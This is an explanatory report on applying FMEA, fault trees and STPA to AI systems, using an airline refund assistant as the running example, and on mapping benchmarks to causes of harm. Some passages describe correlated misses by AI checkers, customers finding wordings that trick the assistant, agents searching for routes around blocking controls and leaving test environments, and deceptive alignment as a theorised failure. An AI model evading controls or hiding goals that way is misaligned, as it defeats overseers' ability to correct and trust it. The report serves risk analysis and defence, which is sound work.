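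An FMEA team usually considers one failure per row. This can mislead when a fault reaches a customer only if several controls fail too, because the team has to know whether they tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose two AI checkers, A and B, examine every answer from the refund assistant, and each misses 5% of errors. If their misses are independent, the share of errors that both miss is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%.

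Now suppose that B misses 60% of the errors that A has missed, because the same policy pages confuse both. The share becomes

0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03, or 3%.

Out of 10,000 wrong answers, 300 would get past both checkers instead of 25, which is 12 times as many. Testing each checker separately would not reveal the difference, because B can still miss 5% overall if it misses only about 2% of the errors that A catches.

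The airline has to test both checkers on the same errors. If it plants 200 errors, A should miss about 10. Of those 10, B would miss an average of 0.5 if the misses were independent, but about 6 in the correlated case. A fairly small test can therefore reveal a strong dependence, but can only roughly estimate its size.

Language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same answer when both were wrong. In one dataset, each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would have matched a third of the time. Two related Llama models from Meta matched 97% of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture tended to match more often, and so did more accurate models.

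Those figures measure which wrong answer models choose when both fail, but not how often both fail. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that covers both. Among pairs of answers where at least one model is wrong, it is the share where both give the same wrong answer. A checker can miss an error in only one way, so two checkers that miss the same error always count as giving the same wrong answer. In the correlated case, at least one checker misses 5% + 5% − 3% = 7% of errors and both miss 3%, so the share is 3 ÷ 7, or 43%. If the misses were independent, it would be under 3%.

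Buying the second checker from a different company may help less than the airline hopes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with models from Anthropic's Claude family on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got the same six questions wrong, and some of the wrong answers shared by the two companies' models were highly confident. The sample is small, not every comparison was statistically significant, and flawed questions could explain part of the overlap. Still, the results are a reason not to treat agreement between suppliers' models as proof that an answer is right.

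It is better to choose checkers that work in different ways. Pan and colleagues advise against multiplying reliabilities unless there is evidence that the stages are independent, and note that a stage with no new information only reprocesses what earlier stages had. A script that compares every deadline in an answer with a table of current rules will have its own faults, but it won't misread a paragraph the way a language model does.

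Fault trees, like the one Mercolli and colleagues drew for the clinic, are useful for failures that combine, with OR gates where one cause is enough and AND gates where several must occur together. "A false rule reaches a customer" needs a wrong answer AND a miss by A AND a miss by B. As Touzet and colleagues explain, the tree helps identify minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that produce the event at the top. If the checkers are unrelated, each cut set here has three members. If one badly written page can mislead the assistant and both checkers, that page is a cut set by itself, and three separate FMEA rows would not show this. The tree does not supply the probabilities. At the AND gate, the airline has to use B's 60% miss rate after a miss by A, not its overall rate of 5%.

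### Attackers and goal-directed agents

Unlike a worn valve, an attacker learns from failed attempts. In Touzet and colleagues' example of a system that detects phishing emails, attackers use what they learned from their first 100 failures to design attempt 101. A statistical model that treats every attempt as independent and identical will therefore underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds.

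The airline could face the same problem with its customers. Suppose a customer finds a wording that makes the assistant promise a refund, and posts it online. The failure might occur once in 10,000 conversations on Monday and hundreds of times on Tuesday, even though the assistant has not changed. Monday's occurrence rating could be accurate and still be a poor basis for a decision.

Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, consider probabilistic risk analysis impractical for systems built on language models, particularly against adversaries who adapt. The conventional formula is

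*R* = Σ *f*ᵢ*c*ᵢ

where *f*ᵢ is how often event *i* happens in a year and *c*ᵢ is the damage each time. The formula needs a complete list of events and a frequency for each, and for these systems analysts usually have neither. Gutfraind and Bier instead offer a catalogue of more than 100 strategies that don't depend on probabilities, such as using several different filters, giving attackers fewer ways in, and handing over to a person when something unusual happens.

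They still recommend failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), which adds a criticality ranking to FMEA. An incomplete list of failures can still prompt useful controls, but a total risk calculated from it omits any failures the list missed. One project provides a little evidence that the catalogue is a useful source of ideas. The project aimed to reduce false statements by a retrieval-based assistant, and reviewers judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project. It did not cover security, so it doesn't show that the strategies stop attackers.

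For deliberate failures, the airline would do better to assume that someone will try, then ask how much effort it would take to succeed and what they could gain. A payment limit outside the assistant's control helps against wordings nobody has thought of yet.

The same reasoning applies to an agent that pursues a goal. If a control blocks the permitted route, the agent may search for another, as agents did in the 2026 incidents when they left their test environments. An agent can do this without malice, simply by persistently looking for ways to finish its task. Gutfraind and Bier say that designers must increasingly consider language models as potential adversaries.

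### Failures that nobody notices

To rate detection from evidence, a team has to learn about some of the failures it missed. When a pump fails quietly, someone usually notices once the water stops. But a customer who believes a false refund rule and gives up a valid claim may never contact the airline again, so the team has no complaint to count. Participants interviewed by Rismani and colleagues said they had no rigorous way to find social and ethical risks after launch unless users, the media or outside auditors reported them.

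Reading a model's explanation of its answer is only a partial remedy. Pan and colleagues warn that a fluent chain of reasoning can justify an answer after the fact. A reviewer who approves the explanation may not have checked the process that produced the answer.

Planted errors are a better basis for a rating because they give a measured miss rate, as in the airline's test of its reviewers. But they cover only errors that somebody knew how to make. For other errors, a team can follow Mercolli and colleagues and enter a 10 for the worst case. This is prudent, but it gives the same number to "reviewers miss 90% of these" and "nobody knows what reviewers miss". The team should write down which one it means, because a known high miss rate calls for better review, while an unknown one calls for a test.

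### Equal scores for unequal risks

Even with sound ratings, the risk priority number can put the wrong problem first. Suppose the refund assistant occasionally shows a customer someone else's booking details, which the airline rates 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 5 for detection. It also quotes the wrong baggage fee, with ratings of 5, 6 and 3:

- Booking details: 9 × 2 × 5 = 90
- Baggage fee: 5 × 6 × 3 = 90

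Few people would consider a privacy breach and a baggage overcharge equally urgent. The tie also breaks if the team raises both detection ratings by just one point, which brings the privacy breach to 108 and puts the baggage overcharge ahead at 120.

The underlying problem is that the ratings are ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. On the medical scale that Mercolli and colleagues used, the frequency rises at least 500-fold between occurrence ratings of 1 and 10, but the RPN rises only tenfold. The RPN also looks more precise than it is, because only 120 of the values from 1 to 1,000 are possible.

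Severity is harder to rate for AI agents. Pan and colleagues note that most agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic, and a single rating has to cover them all. The airline could give the serious cases their own row if it can tell in advance what makes them serious.

The direction of the detection scale also causes trouble. Rismani and colleagues describe FMEA as using a detection score that rises as a failure becomes more likely to be detected. Multiplying such a score into the RPN would give priority to the failures that are easiest to catch.

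In 2019, the American and German car industry associations, AIAG and VDA, replaced the RPN with "action priority" in their joint handbook. A team looks up a failure's severity, occurrence and detection ratings in a table, which gives a high, medium or low priority. Severity counts most, then occurrence, then detection. For a high priority, the team must either act or record why the existing controls are adequate.

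This is an improvement because the trade-offs are now set out in a table instead of following from a multiplication. Three grades produce even more ties than 120 numbers, but people are less likely to mistake "medium" for a measurement. The ratings themselves are no better than before, including any guesses about how often a language model will fail.

### The "deceptive alignment" row

Deceptive alignment is the idea that a model with goals of its own might behave well in training to keep them, then pursue them later. Touzet and colleagues use it to illustrate FMEA for advanced AI. The table shows their row, slightly shortened, beside one that describes only what an observer could see.

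| | As published | Rearranged |
|---|---|---|
| Component | An alignment mechanism, such as learning from human feedback | The trained agent |
| Failure mode | Deceptive alignment occurs | The agent takes a harmful action that nobody requested |
| Cause | Training rewards outputs that trick human reviewers | To be established: hidden goals, a misread instruction, text planted by an attacker, or a learned habit of exploiting the scoring rule |
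| Effect | The system takes harmful, unprompted actions to achieve its goals, causing economic or physical damage | Economic or physical damage |

A failure mode has to be visible from outside. "Deceptive alignment occurs" doesn't qualify, because a deceptively aligned model would look well behaved until it acted. Deceptive alignment is a proposed mechanism, and the visible failure is in the effect column. Elsewhere in the same overview, Touzet and colleagues use deceptive alignment as a cause in a diagram of how people might lose control of an AI agent.

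The link between their cause and their failure mode also needs evidence. Training that rewards tricking reviewers could produce a model that hides its mistakes or tells people what they want to hear. Such a model would be a problem, but it need not be protecting any lasting goal. The idea that this training leads a model to protect such a goal is a causal theory that researchers can test, but the row lists no observations that would settle it.

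Its ratings don't help either. Touzet and colleagues rate severity as catastrophic, occurrence as low but not zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low, "by definition". On a 10-point scale, severity and detection would both be about 10, so even the lowest occurrence rating of 1 would give an RPN of 100. That would meet the threshold in the surface-guided radiotherapy study without any evidence of how often the failure happens. Any other failure theorized to be catastrophic and undetectable would also meet it.

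In an FMEA, the theory of hidden goals belongs in the cause column alongside other possible causes, because a control designed for hidden goals may do nothing about a misread instruction. The theory is still worth investigating. Engineers routinely include failures that have never happened, and it would be absurd to wait for a catastrophe before listing it. Touzet and colleagues offer the row as an illustration, and they say its score justifies more quantification as well as mitigation.

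### Harm without a faulty part

In the maintenance case from Pan and colleagues, a technician followed an outdated procedure although no single part seemed to have failed. FMEA can overlook cases like this because each row begins with something going wrong in a part or step. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, trace STPA to Leveson's view that most accidents in complex, software-intensive systems begin with unsafe interactions between components that each work "as designed".

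Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three AI systems. One is a model under development in the Netherlands that would warn doctors of late-onset sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in premature babies. Another, in Canada, learns to set insulin doses for people with diabetes. The third case covers image generators that artists use for storyboards. The analysis of the sepsis system goes through these steps:

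1. **Losses.** The analyst lists what people could lose. Here that includes a baby's life or health, staff time, a doctor's reputation and patients' privacy.
2. **Hazards.** The analyst draws a boundary around what the people involved can control, and lists states of that system that could lead to a loss. One hazard is that a doctor misdiagnoses a patient.
3. **Control structure.** The analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls what. Control actions run in one direction and feedback in the other. If doctors are free to ignore the alarm, it is feedback to them. If the hospital requires them to follow it, the alarm becomes a control action and the software constrains the doctor.
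4. **Unsafe control actions.** For each control action, the analyst considers what happens if someone omits it, takes it when it is unsafe, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or too short a time. A doctor might, for example, order a blood test too late.
5. **Loss scenarios.** The analyst works out how each unsafe action could come about. The doctor may not understand why the alarm went off, and so order the wrong test.

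In that last scenario, the model's prediction can be correct and the laboratory can do its job. The fault is in the doctor's understanding of the system, which no test of the model alone would measure.

The sepsis analysis also identified a problem that could distort a benchmark. The team preparing the data might include clinical variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. A model trained on them would probably score well on past records, because doctors' suspicions help predict sepsis. But the system is meant to warn doctors before they suspect sepsis, and this model might flag only the cases they already suspect.

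The other two cases show both overlap with FMEA and differences from it. In the insulin system, one unsafe control action is the pump releasing too little insulin, which an ordinary FMEA should also find. For the image generators, the losses include creativity and diversity as well as quality. A developer might set a safety filter at the wrong threshold because the analyst responsible for the safety requirements had no time to review the data before launch, and replacing the filter would not fix the lack of review time.

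At the airline, an analyst using STPA would examine the role of the staff who publish fare rules. One of their control actions is to withdraw the old policy, and omitting or delaying it is unsafe. A plausible loss scenario is that they think publishing a new page replaces the old one, and nobody shows them what the retriever returns. The earlier FMEA table lists "nobody withdrew the old document" as a cause but doesn't explain why sensible people might leave it in place. The STPA scenario offers an explanation, and the airline could respond by sending these staff a regular report of the documents the retriever returns for customers' questions.

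The case studies show that analysts can apply STPA to AI systems and get plausible scenarios, but not that it finds more than FMEA would have, because Rismani and colleagues did not compare STPA with FMEA or check whether the predicted hazards occurred. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to a frontier AI scenario and found that it could identify causes that less structured analysis may miss.

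STPA also explains little about what happens inside a neural network. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani and colleagues found it hard to draw a system boundary around a model because developers choose its architecture and training data but don't control what it learns. They add that control and feedback poorly describe some human relationships, such as when people make decisions together.

### What practitioners thought of the two methods

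For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies between June and August 2022. All worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. They were 11 researchers, 9 analysts or advisers, 8 managers and 2 engineers, and none had expertise in safety engineering.

Most interviews lasted about an hour, and the first part covered how participants already handled risks. The interviewer then spent about five minutes introducing each method, with a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and about ten minutes discussing it. The order alternated between interviews so that coming first would not always favour the same method.

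Participants liked the structure of both methods. With FMEA, they found it easy to name failure modes, such as a chatbot that responds unfavourably to people from poorer postcodes, but doubted they could list them all. They also wanted to know whether the "effect" column should cover losses to the company, the users or society. Several felt that FMEA paid too little attention to how people would use a system.

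STPA appealed to participants because it starts with people and what they could lose. Some worried that diagrams of control loops would misrepresent social relationships, and participants also found it hard to decide where a system ends. They were concerned about using either FMEA or STPA on a general-purpose model with many uses or no defined use. This is a serious difficulty for developers of language models, but less so for the airline, which knows what its assistant is for.

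Many participants expected their employers to be the main obstacle. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would need to hire a new type of person. Participants expected STPA to need more coordination between teams than FMEA, which resembled exercises that some of them already did.

These are first impressions from people who had just heard of at least one of the methods and did not carry out a full analysis with either. They are useful evidence of what might stop a company from adopting FMEA or STPA, but weak evidence of which method would prevent more harm. Rismani and colleagues also cite a smaller study, with eight participants, which concluded that existing hazard analysis tools cannot readily support machine learning systems.

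### Costs and choice of method

Tetteh and colleagues describe the amount of work STPA takes, rather than its value, as the main constraint on using it. When they ran an STPA tool with language models from five suppliers, it produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. Someone then has to check each one, work out how it could happen and decide what would prevent it. STPA doesn't estimate frequencies, so a team also needs another way to decide where to begin.

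Language models can reduce the drafting time, but they add to the checking. Tetteh and colleagues warn that these models may cite safety standards that don't exist or write requirements too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe".

The effort can still be reasonable for an important system. Mylius describes a Google pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. Finding the same defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, although the judgement was made in hindsight and concerns one company's service.

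The airline could run a short FMEA on the whole assistant and use STPA only for the parts where staff, software and customers depend on one another, such as publishing policies and approving refunds.

| Kind of cause | Refund assistant example | Method to start with | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A part or step with a clear function fails | The payment tool pays twice | FMEA | Combinations of failures are easy to miss |
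| The system or its surroundings change | A new fare rule makes old answers wrong | FMEA with dated ratings, plus monitoring | Ratings expire, sometimes without notice |
| Several failures coincide | The assistant and both checkers misread a page | Fault tree, with joint tests of the checkers | It covers only the causes that someone has listed |
| People and software interact unsafely | Staff don't know that the retriever still returns old policies | STPA | It takes time and gives no frequencies |
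| Someone wants the failure to happen | A customer searches for wording that wins a refund | Attack testing, plus limits on what the assistant can do | Past attack rates may not predict future ones |
| The suspected mechanism is inside the model | The model has learned to hide uncertainty | Experiments on the model, with the visible failure recorded in an FMEA | Several mechanisms can produce the same behaviour |

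## How to match measurements to the causes of a hazard

A hazard analysis gives the airline a list of causes, most of which nobody has measured yet. If the team works from causes to measurements, a cause that nobody measures shows up as an empty row. Starting with existing benchmarks and matching each to a cause hides these gaps. Almost any test of a language model has something to do with almost any failure of one, so every cause soon appears to have a test.

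### The mapping procedure

For each cause, the team writes down five things:

1. what someone would observe if this cause were at work, and would not observe otherwise
2. where in the system they would observe it
3. the conditions under which the cause would show itself
4. the measure that captures the observation
5. the value of that measure that counts as unsafe.

The place, the measure and the unsafe value correspond to links in the component-to-harm chain. The observation and the conditions tie the measurement to one cause.

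Choosing the observation usually takes the most thought. "The customer gets the wrong deadline" doesn't distinguish between the refund assistant's three mechanisms, because all of them produce it. To tell them apart, the airline needs to know which document the retriever returned and where the rule in the answer came from. An airline that stores conversations but not the retrieved documents has to change its logging before it starts measuring.

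Test conditions matter because a cause can be present without having any effect. If the airline tests its assistant on a copy of the archive with the old pages removed, the retriever will pass no matter how badly it handles dates.

| Cause | Observation | Where | Conditions | Measure | Unsafe value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The retriever returns a superseded policy | The retrieved page is out of date and the answer repeats its rule | Retriever log | Old and new versions are both in the archive | Share of searches that return a superseded page | Over 1 in 1,000 |
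| The model invents a rule | The answer contains a rule that appears in no document | Answer, compared with the archive | The retriever finds nothing relevant | Share of these questions that get an invented rule | Over 4 in 100 |
| The model misreads the current policy | The answer contradicts the current page | Answer, compared with the retrieved page | The model has the current page, and confusing pages are as common as in real use | Share of these answers that contradict the page | Over 1 in 200 |

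The unsafe values are invented, but they follow from the airline's earlier criterion that at least 99% of answers should be correct. That leaves room for 10 wrong answers in 1,000, which the team divides among the three mechanisms. Suppose the model always repeats a superseded rule when it gets one, and the retriever finds nothing relevant for 10% of questions. At the limits in the table, the error rate would be

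0.001 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.04 + 0.899 × 0.005 ≈ 0.0095, or 0.95%.

Superseded pages get the lowest limit because reviewers are worst at spotting them. The limits also depend on one another. If the airline filled the gaps in its archive so that the retriever found nothing for only 2% of questions, the airline could tolerate invented rules in 18% of those cases and keep the same total.

Each limit needs a test large enough to check it. When a test of *N* cases finds no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 3/*N* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). To check its limits, the airline would need about 3,000 searches without a superseded page, 600 answers without a misreading, and 75 unanswerable questions without an invented rule. The 3,000 searches may take the least work to check, because a script can compare dates, whereas a person may have to read the 600 answers.

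### Direct, proxy or unmeasured

The team then gives each cause one of three marks. A cause is "direct" if someone has recorded the listed observation under the listed conditions, in the system that customers use or a faithful copy of it. It is "proxy" if the team has some other number that it expects to rise and fall with the cause. The team also writes down why it expects this and what could break the connection. Every other cause is "unmeasured", including any with a suitable test that nobody has run.

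Suppose the airline is considering two general question-answering benchmarks. One is MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The other is a reading test that gives the model a passage and asks questions about it. The table compares them with the airline's own tests.

| Cause | MMLU | Reading test | Airline's accuracy test, answers only | Tests from the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
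| Superseded policy | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Proxy | Direct |
| Invented rule | Weak proxy | Unmeasured | Proxy | Direct |
| Misread policy | Unmeasured | Proxy | Proxy | Direct |

MMLU involves no documents, so it can't test whether a model retrieves the right one or reads it correctly. It might be a proxy for invented rules if models that get more exam questions wrong also make up more refund rules. That connection is weak, because guessing can earn marks in a multiple-choice exam, while the refund assistant should decline when it has no rule to quote. The reading test supplies the correct passage, so it can be a proxy only for misreading. Each general benchmark covers at most one mechanism, and neither covers superseded policies, which were the airline's most urgent problem.

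All three mechanisms affect the score on the airline's original accuracy test, but the test is a proxy for superseded policies only if the archive still contains the old pages and the answer key is up to date.

Some causes lie outside the software. In the earlier STPA example, staff might think a new page automatically replaces the old one. The airline can check for this in the publishing system by measuring the time between publishing a new policy and withdrawing the old one. No set of customer questions measures that delay, but tracking it could warn the airline before the first customer gets a wrong answer. Another row might read "customers book without checking the policy page". Unless the airline studies what customers do after a chat, it should mark that row "unmeasured".

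### What existing measures cover

A team filling in such a map will find many measures, but few that come with all five entries. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani and colleagues coded 791 measures from 257 papers, all intended to assess whether AI systems meet ethical principles. They linked 57.3% of the measures to the model, 42.6% to its output, 25.4% to the interaction between users and output, and 16.2% to data or other input. The shares total more than 100% because some measures concern several components. The refund assistant's hazard arises in the interaction, when a customer relies on an answer, so most of these measures would not measure it directly.

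Only 26.9% of the measures came with a criterion. For the rest, a team would have to decide which values are unsafe. Even a stated criterion can be hard to use. For example, one criterion is that a good explanation of a model's decision should be "stable", with no indication of how stable. A more usable one is the rule of thumb that a disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most advantaged group's. Only a few papers, all on energy use and emissions, discussed how to use their measures for long-term monitoring. The airline would need such monitoring because its archive keeps changing.

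Rismani and colleagues found no component-level measure that anyone had traced empirically to a harm users experienced. One of their examples is the HONEST score, the share of a model's completions that contain offensive language. A high score indicates a hazard, but not who read the offensive text or how it affected them.

The survey's database search covered papers from January 2017 to August 2023, and the researchers stopped collecting studies in February 2024, so the survey misses most of the work on recent language models and agents. Nearly half of the measures it collected concern fairness. Its percentages therefore describe an earlier literature on AI ethics better than safety testing in 2026.

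In a newer survey, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) coded 210 safety benchmarks by hand. They describe their counts as indicative of trends rather than precise.

| Feature | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests known risks that the designers defined in advance | 170 | 81% |
| Relies on pass-or-fail proportions | 166 | 79% |
| Uses isolated single turns | 143 | 68% |
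| Bases definitions or proxies on an outside framework, regulation or standard | 79 | 38% |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 | 17% |
| Gives a principled reason for those levels | 14 | 7% |

Testing predefined risks can be reasonable, since the airline's map is also a predefined list. The mistake is to treat a good score as evidence about risks that nobody listed. A pass-or-fail rate can inform the occurrence rating in a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), but not the severity rating.

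Yu and colleagues also describe many safety scores as a proxy of a proxy, because designers first turn an abstract idea such as "safety" into a set of prompts and then reduce the responses to a number. A team that uses such a score in its map has to justify both steps.

The reliance on single turns matters most for agents. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 benchmarks and describes several faults that would concern an airline whose assistant could pay refunds. The agent might send money to the wrong account, or make an irreversible payment without asking for confirmation. It might also lose a safety instruction such as "confirm before paying", because when a conversation becomes too long for the model to process at once, the software around it may replace the earlier part with a summary that leaves the instruction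 out.

The map needs a column for conditions because of faults like this last one, which a test with one question and one answer will never trigger. A tester has to make the conversation long enough to force a summary, then check whether the instruction is still there. Li and colleagues also found that agent benchmarks test attacks from outside far more than faults that arise within the agent. The airline should therefore find a ready-made test more easily for customers who try to trick its assistant than for instructions that disappear.

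A model that does well on one safety benchmark won't necessarily do well on others. Li and colleagues ranked twelve models on four benchmarks covering harmful requests, instructions hidden in outside data, and goals pursued at the expense of safety constraints. Kendall's *W*, which ranges from 0 for no agreement between rankings to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.10, with no statistical evidence of agreement. Four benchmarks are too few to establish how safety scores relate in general, but the result is a reason to require a separate measurement for each cause.

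### Maps that start from a list of harms

Many published mappings start at the other end, with a list of harms or harmful content, and attach tests to each item. AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark introduced earlier, has 12 "hazard categories" in three groups:

- Physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- Nonphysical: intellectual property, defamation, nonviolent crimes, hate and privacy.
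- Contextual: sexual content and specialised advice. An assessor can leave these out where they don't matter.

The official test has 12,000 confidential prompts, 1,000 for each category. They represent malicious or vulnerable users, some of whom try simple tricks such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Ghosh and colleagues say their taxonomy applies to hazardous content and "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm".

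In the category for specialised advice, which includes legal and financial questions, the assessment rules require a disclaimer and bar assessors from judging accuracy. If an assessor counted a refund question as a request for legal or financial advice, a false answer that told the customer to check with an expert would pass, while a correct answer without a disclaimer would fail. The rule is defensible for general chatbots, because assessors can't verify every medical or legal claim, but it wouldn't detect the refund assistant's hazard at all.

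The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also lists four risks that developers of models with systemic risk must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must look for risks arising from their own model's capabilities as well. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that following the Code is voluntary but gives developers a presumption that they comply with the corresponding parts of the AI Act.

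Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, estimated how well popular benchmarks cover those four risks. They collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU, BBQ (a test of social bias) and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of difficult questions written by experts). A language model then labelled each question with whichever of 13 capabilities and 9 propensities (behavioural tendencies) from the Code the question seemed to test. The researchers had compared the model's labels with human experts' labels on 597 questions and found substantial agreement.

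On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's questions received the label for a tendency to hallucinate (present false information as fact), and 31.2% received the label for unreliable performance. No questions received the labels for evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research.

The Code doesn't specify which capabilities and propensities contribute to which risk, so Prandi and colleagues decided this themselves and added up the labels. The last column below shows how many labels were for the capability closest in name to the risk.

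| Risk | All labels counted towards it | As a share of all questions | Labels for the closest capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 (manipulate, persuade or deceive) |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 (CBRN capabilities) |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 (offensive cyber capabilities) |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 (evade human oversight) |

The percentages are approximate, because a question with two relevant labels counts twice and some label totals differ slightly between the paper's tables. The zeros are more convincing, because a set of school and university exams is unlikely to include questions about self-replication. But they apply only to these six benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues left out many specialised tests and all the confidential evaluations that companies commission.

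More recently, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues assembled 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks for the same four risks and tested 18 models (*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, 2026). They linked each benchmark to specific harms and each harm to one of the Code's risks. They don't consider this mapping definitive and accept that experts may disagree with it.

They also varied the conditions by rewording each item and placing it in a simulated workplace scenario. When they counted only a model's worst response to each item, instead of averaging its responses, safety scores dropped by 14 to 37 points. Some drop was inevitable, because the worst of several results can't be better than their average. Human reviewers also found that 17% of the sampled changes had altered the harm being tested. Even so, the size of the drop suggests that a score under one set of conditions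 can be a poor guide to behaviour under others.

### Why a content category is not a cause

A content category describes the subject of an output but not what caused the system to produce it. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a user that a living person has a criminal record, which is defamation under AILuminate's rules. The model may have invented the conviction, a search tool may have returned a news story about someone with the same name, or the user may have tricked the chatbot into writing it. Each cause would need a different fix, and the defamation score would not help the developer choose one.

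Categories can also hide a cause that several of them share. If a chatbot becomes more willing to answer harmful requests whenever someone claims to be a safety researcher, its results may get worse in all 12 categories. A developer who treated these as 12 separate problems might write 12 sets of extra training examples and leave the shared weakness in place.

Yu and colleagues cite research that found distinct groups of prompts under the single label "violent wrongdoing", including operational planning and role-play in a story. AILuminate's rules make a similar distinction, allowing a fictional robber to encourage an accomplice but not allowing the chatbot to encourage the user. A single score for violent content would combine failures to recognise a dangerous plan with failures to tell fiction from advice.

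Li and colleagues classify some failures of AI agents by cause. When an agent acquires permissions it should not have, they separate cases caused by an attacker from cases where the agent made a mistake while carrying out a legitimate task. This requires more information than the output alone, because someone has to reconstruct what the agent was doing.

Placing harms between benchmarks and risks, as Emmerson and colleagues did, makes a mapping easier to check, but the mapping still leaves out the causes. Saying that a test concerns fraud is more precise than saying it concerns manipulation, but neither description explains why a model would help a fraudster or what would stop it.

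### The case for shared categories

Supporters of shared categories can fairly reply that causes differ too much from product to product. The refund assistant's map is useless for a chatbot that has no retriever, and a regulator can't compare 50 chatbots if each has its own list of causes. Ghosh and colleagues want their categories to give companies, researchers and regulators a common language and a minimum standard. They also note that the internal workings of generative AI are hard to inspect directly, so testers often have to judge a system by its responses. Testers can run a category test without knowing the mechanism, and the test can catch a harmful response whose cause nobody anticipated.

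This argument is particularly strong for general-purpose models. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, classical risk methods assume that analysts can identify most failure modes in advance, which is a poor assumption for systems that people use in open-ended ways. An airline can list most of what its refund assistant is supposed to do, but the company that built the underlying model can't do the same for all its customers, so a list of harms may be its best starting point.

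These are good reasons to use shared categories for screening and comparison, but a category score is not evidence that a particular cause is under control. Two chatbots could get the same privacy grade even if one reveals addresses it learned in training and the other reveals addresses it retrieves from customer files. If the companies running them each added a million customer files, the second chatbot could become much more dangerous while the first stayed the same.

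A team can combine the two approaches by investigating each failure in a category test. It reads the logs, works out what happened, and adds a row to its map if the cause is new. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes a similar framework, in which analysts trace pathways forward from a system's characteristics and backward from the areas where it could do damage.

### Signs of a bad map

A map can look thorough and still reveal very little about a hazard. Several warning signs are visible without running a single test:

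- Most of the apparent coverage comes from loosely related items. In *Bench-2-CoP*, 88.2% coverage of harmful manipulation shrinks to 0.3% if only the 642 questions labelled for manipulation, persuasion or deception count.
- Items carry labels for things they can't show. The labelling model marked 88,648 MMLU questions as tests of hallucination, but a wrong exam answer may only mean that a model doesn't know a fact. It also marked 6,649 text-only MMLU questions as tests of processing images, audio or other media. Prandi and colleagues point out both problems themselves. They add that most of the "misalignment" questions test knowledge of ethical theories, and these questions supply 813 of the 844 labels for loss of control.
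- The same items fill several rows. In Humanity's Last Exam, 1,852 of the 2,500 questions received the label for a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and exactly 1,852 received the label for hallucination. This may mean that the labelling model gave many questions both labels as a set. An item can bear on two causes, but its score then can't separate them.
- The test conditions could never set off the cause. A benchmark of single questions should not count towards a fault that appears only after a long conversation.
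- No result could show that a connection is wrong. "Hallucination contributes to manipulation" is hard to disprove. "If we withdraw the old pages, wrong refund answers will fall by more than half" is a prediction that the airline can check.
- Every row has a test. A real system nearly always has causes that nobody has measured, such as what customers do after reading an answer, so a full table probably means that someone has stretched the definition of a proxy.

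Readers may not notice what a map leaves out. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore the team's dashboard and then rate how well they understood it. Twenty said they understood what the scores represented, but only 10 said they understood what the scores did not represent. The airline should therefore list the unmeasured causes on the same page as its scores.

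## Statistical tests of what a benchmark measures

When the airline marks a test as a proxy, it expects the score to rise and fall with a cause. It can check part of that expectation without an experiment, using only the test items, the scores of several models, and a record of which items each model got right. Psychologists developed these checks for tests of properties such as personality.

| Kind of validity | Question | Usual computation | Result that counts against a benchmark |
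|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the items cover the domain? | Compare the mix of items with the mix of cases in real use | Important kinds of case are rare or missing |
| Convergent | Do tests of the same construct agree? | Correlate how two such tests rank the same models | The correlation is low or negative |
| Discriminant | Do tests of different constructs come apart? | Correlate the test with tests of other constructs | It correlates with them as strongly as with tests of its own construct |
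| Predictive | Do scores forecast later behaviour? | Correlate scores with later outcomes | The score forecasts no better than a simpler measure |

### Coverage of the domain

Suppose 50 of the airline's 1,000 test questions concern fare rules that changed in the past year, and all 40 answers based on superseded policies came from those 50. The other 950 questions produced 20 errors. If 15% of customers' real questions concern recently changed rules, the expected error rate is

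0.15 × 40/50 + 0.85 × 20/950 ≈ 0.138

Accuracy in real use would then be about 86%, compared with 94% on the test, even though the airline graded every test answer correctly. Reweighting can correct the mix of question types, but it can't provide an error rate for a type the test leaves out.

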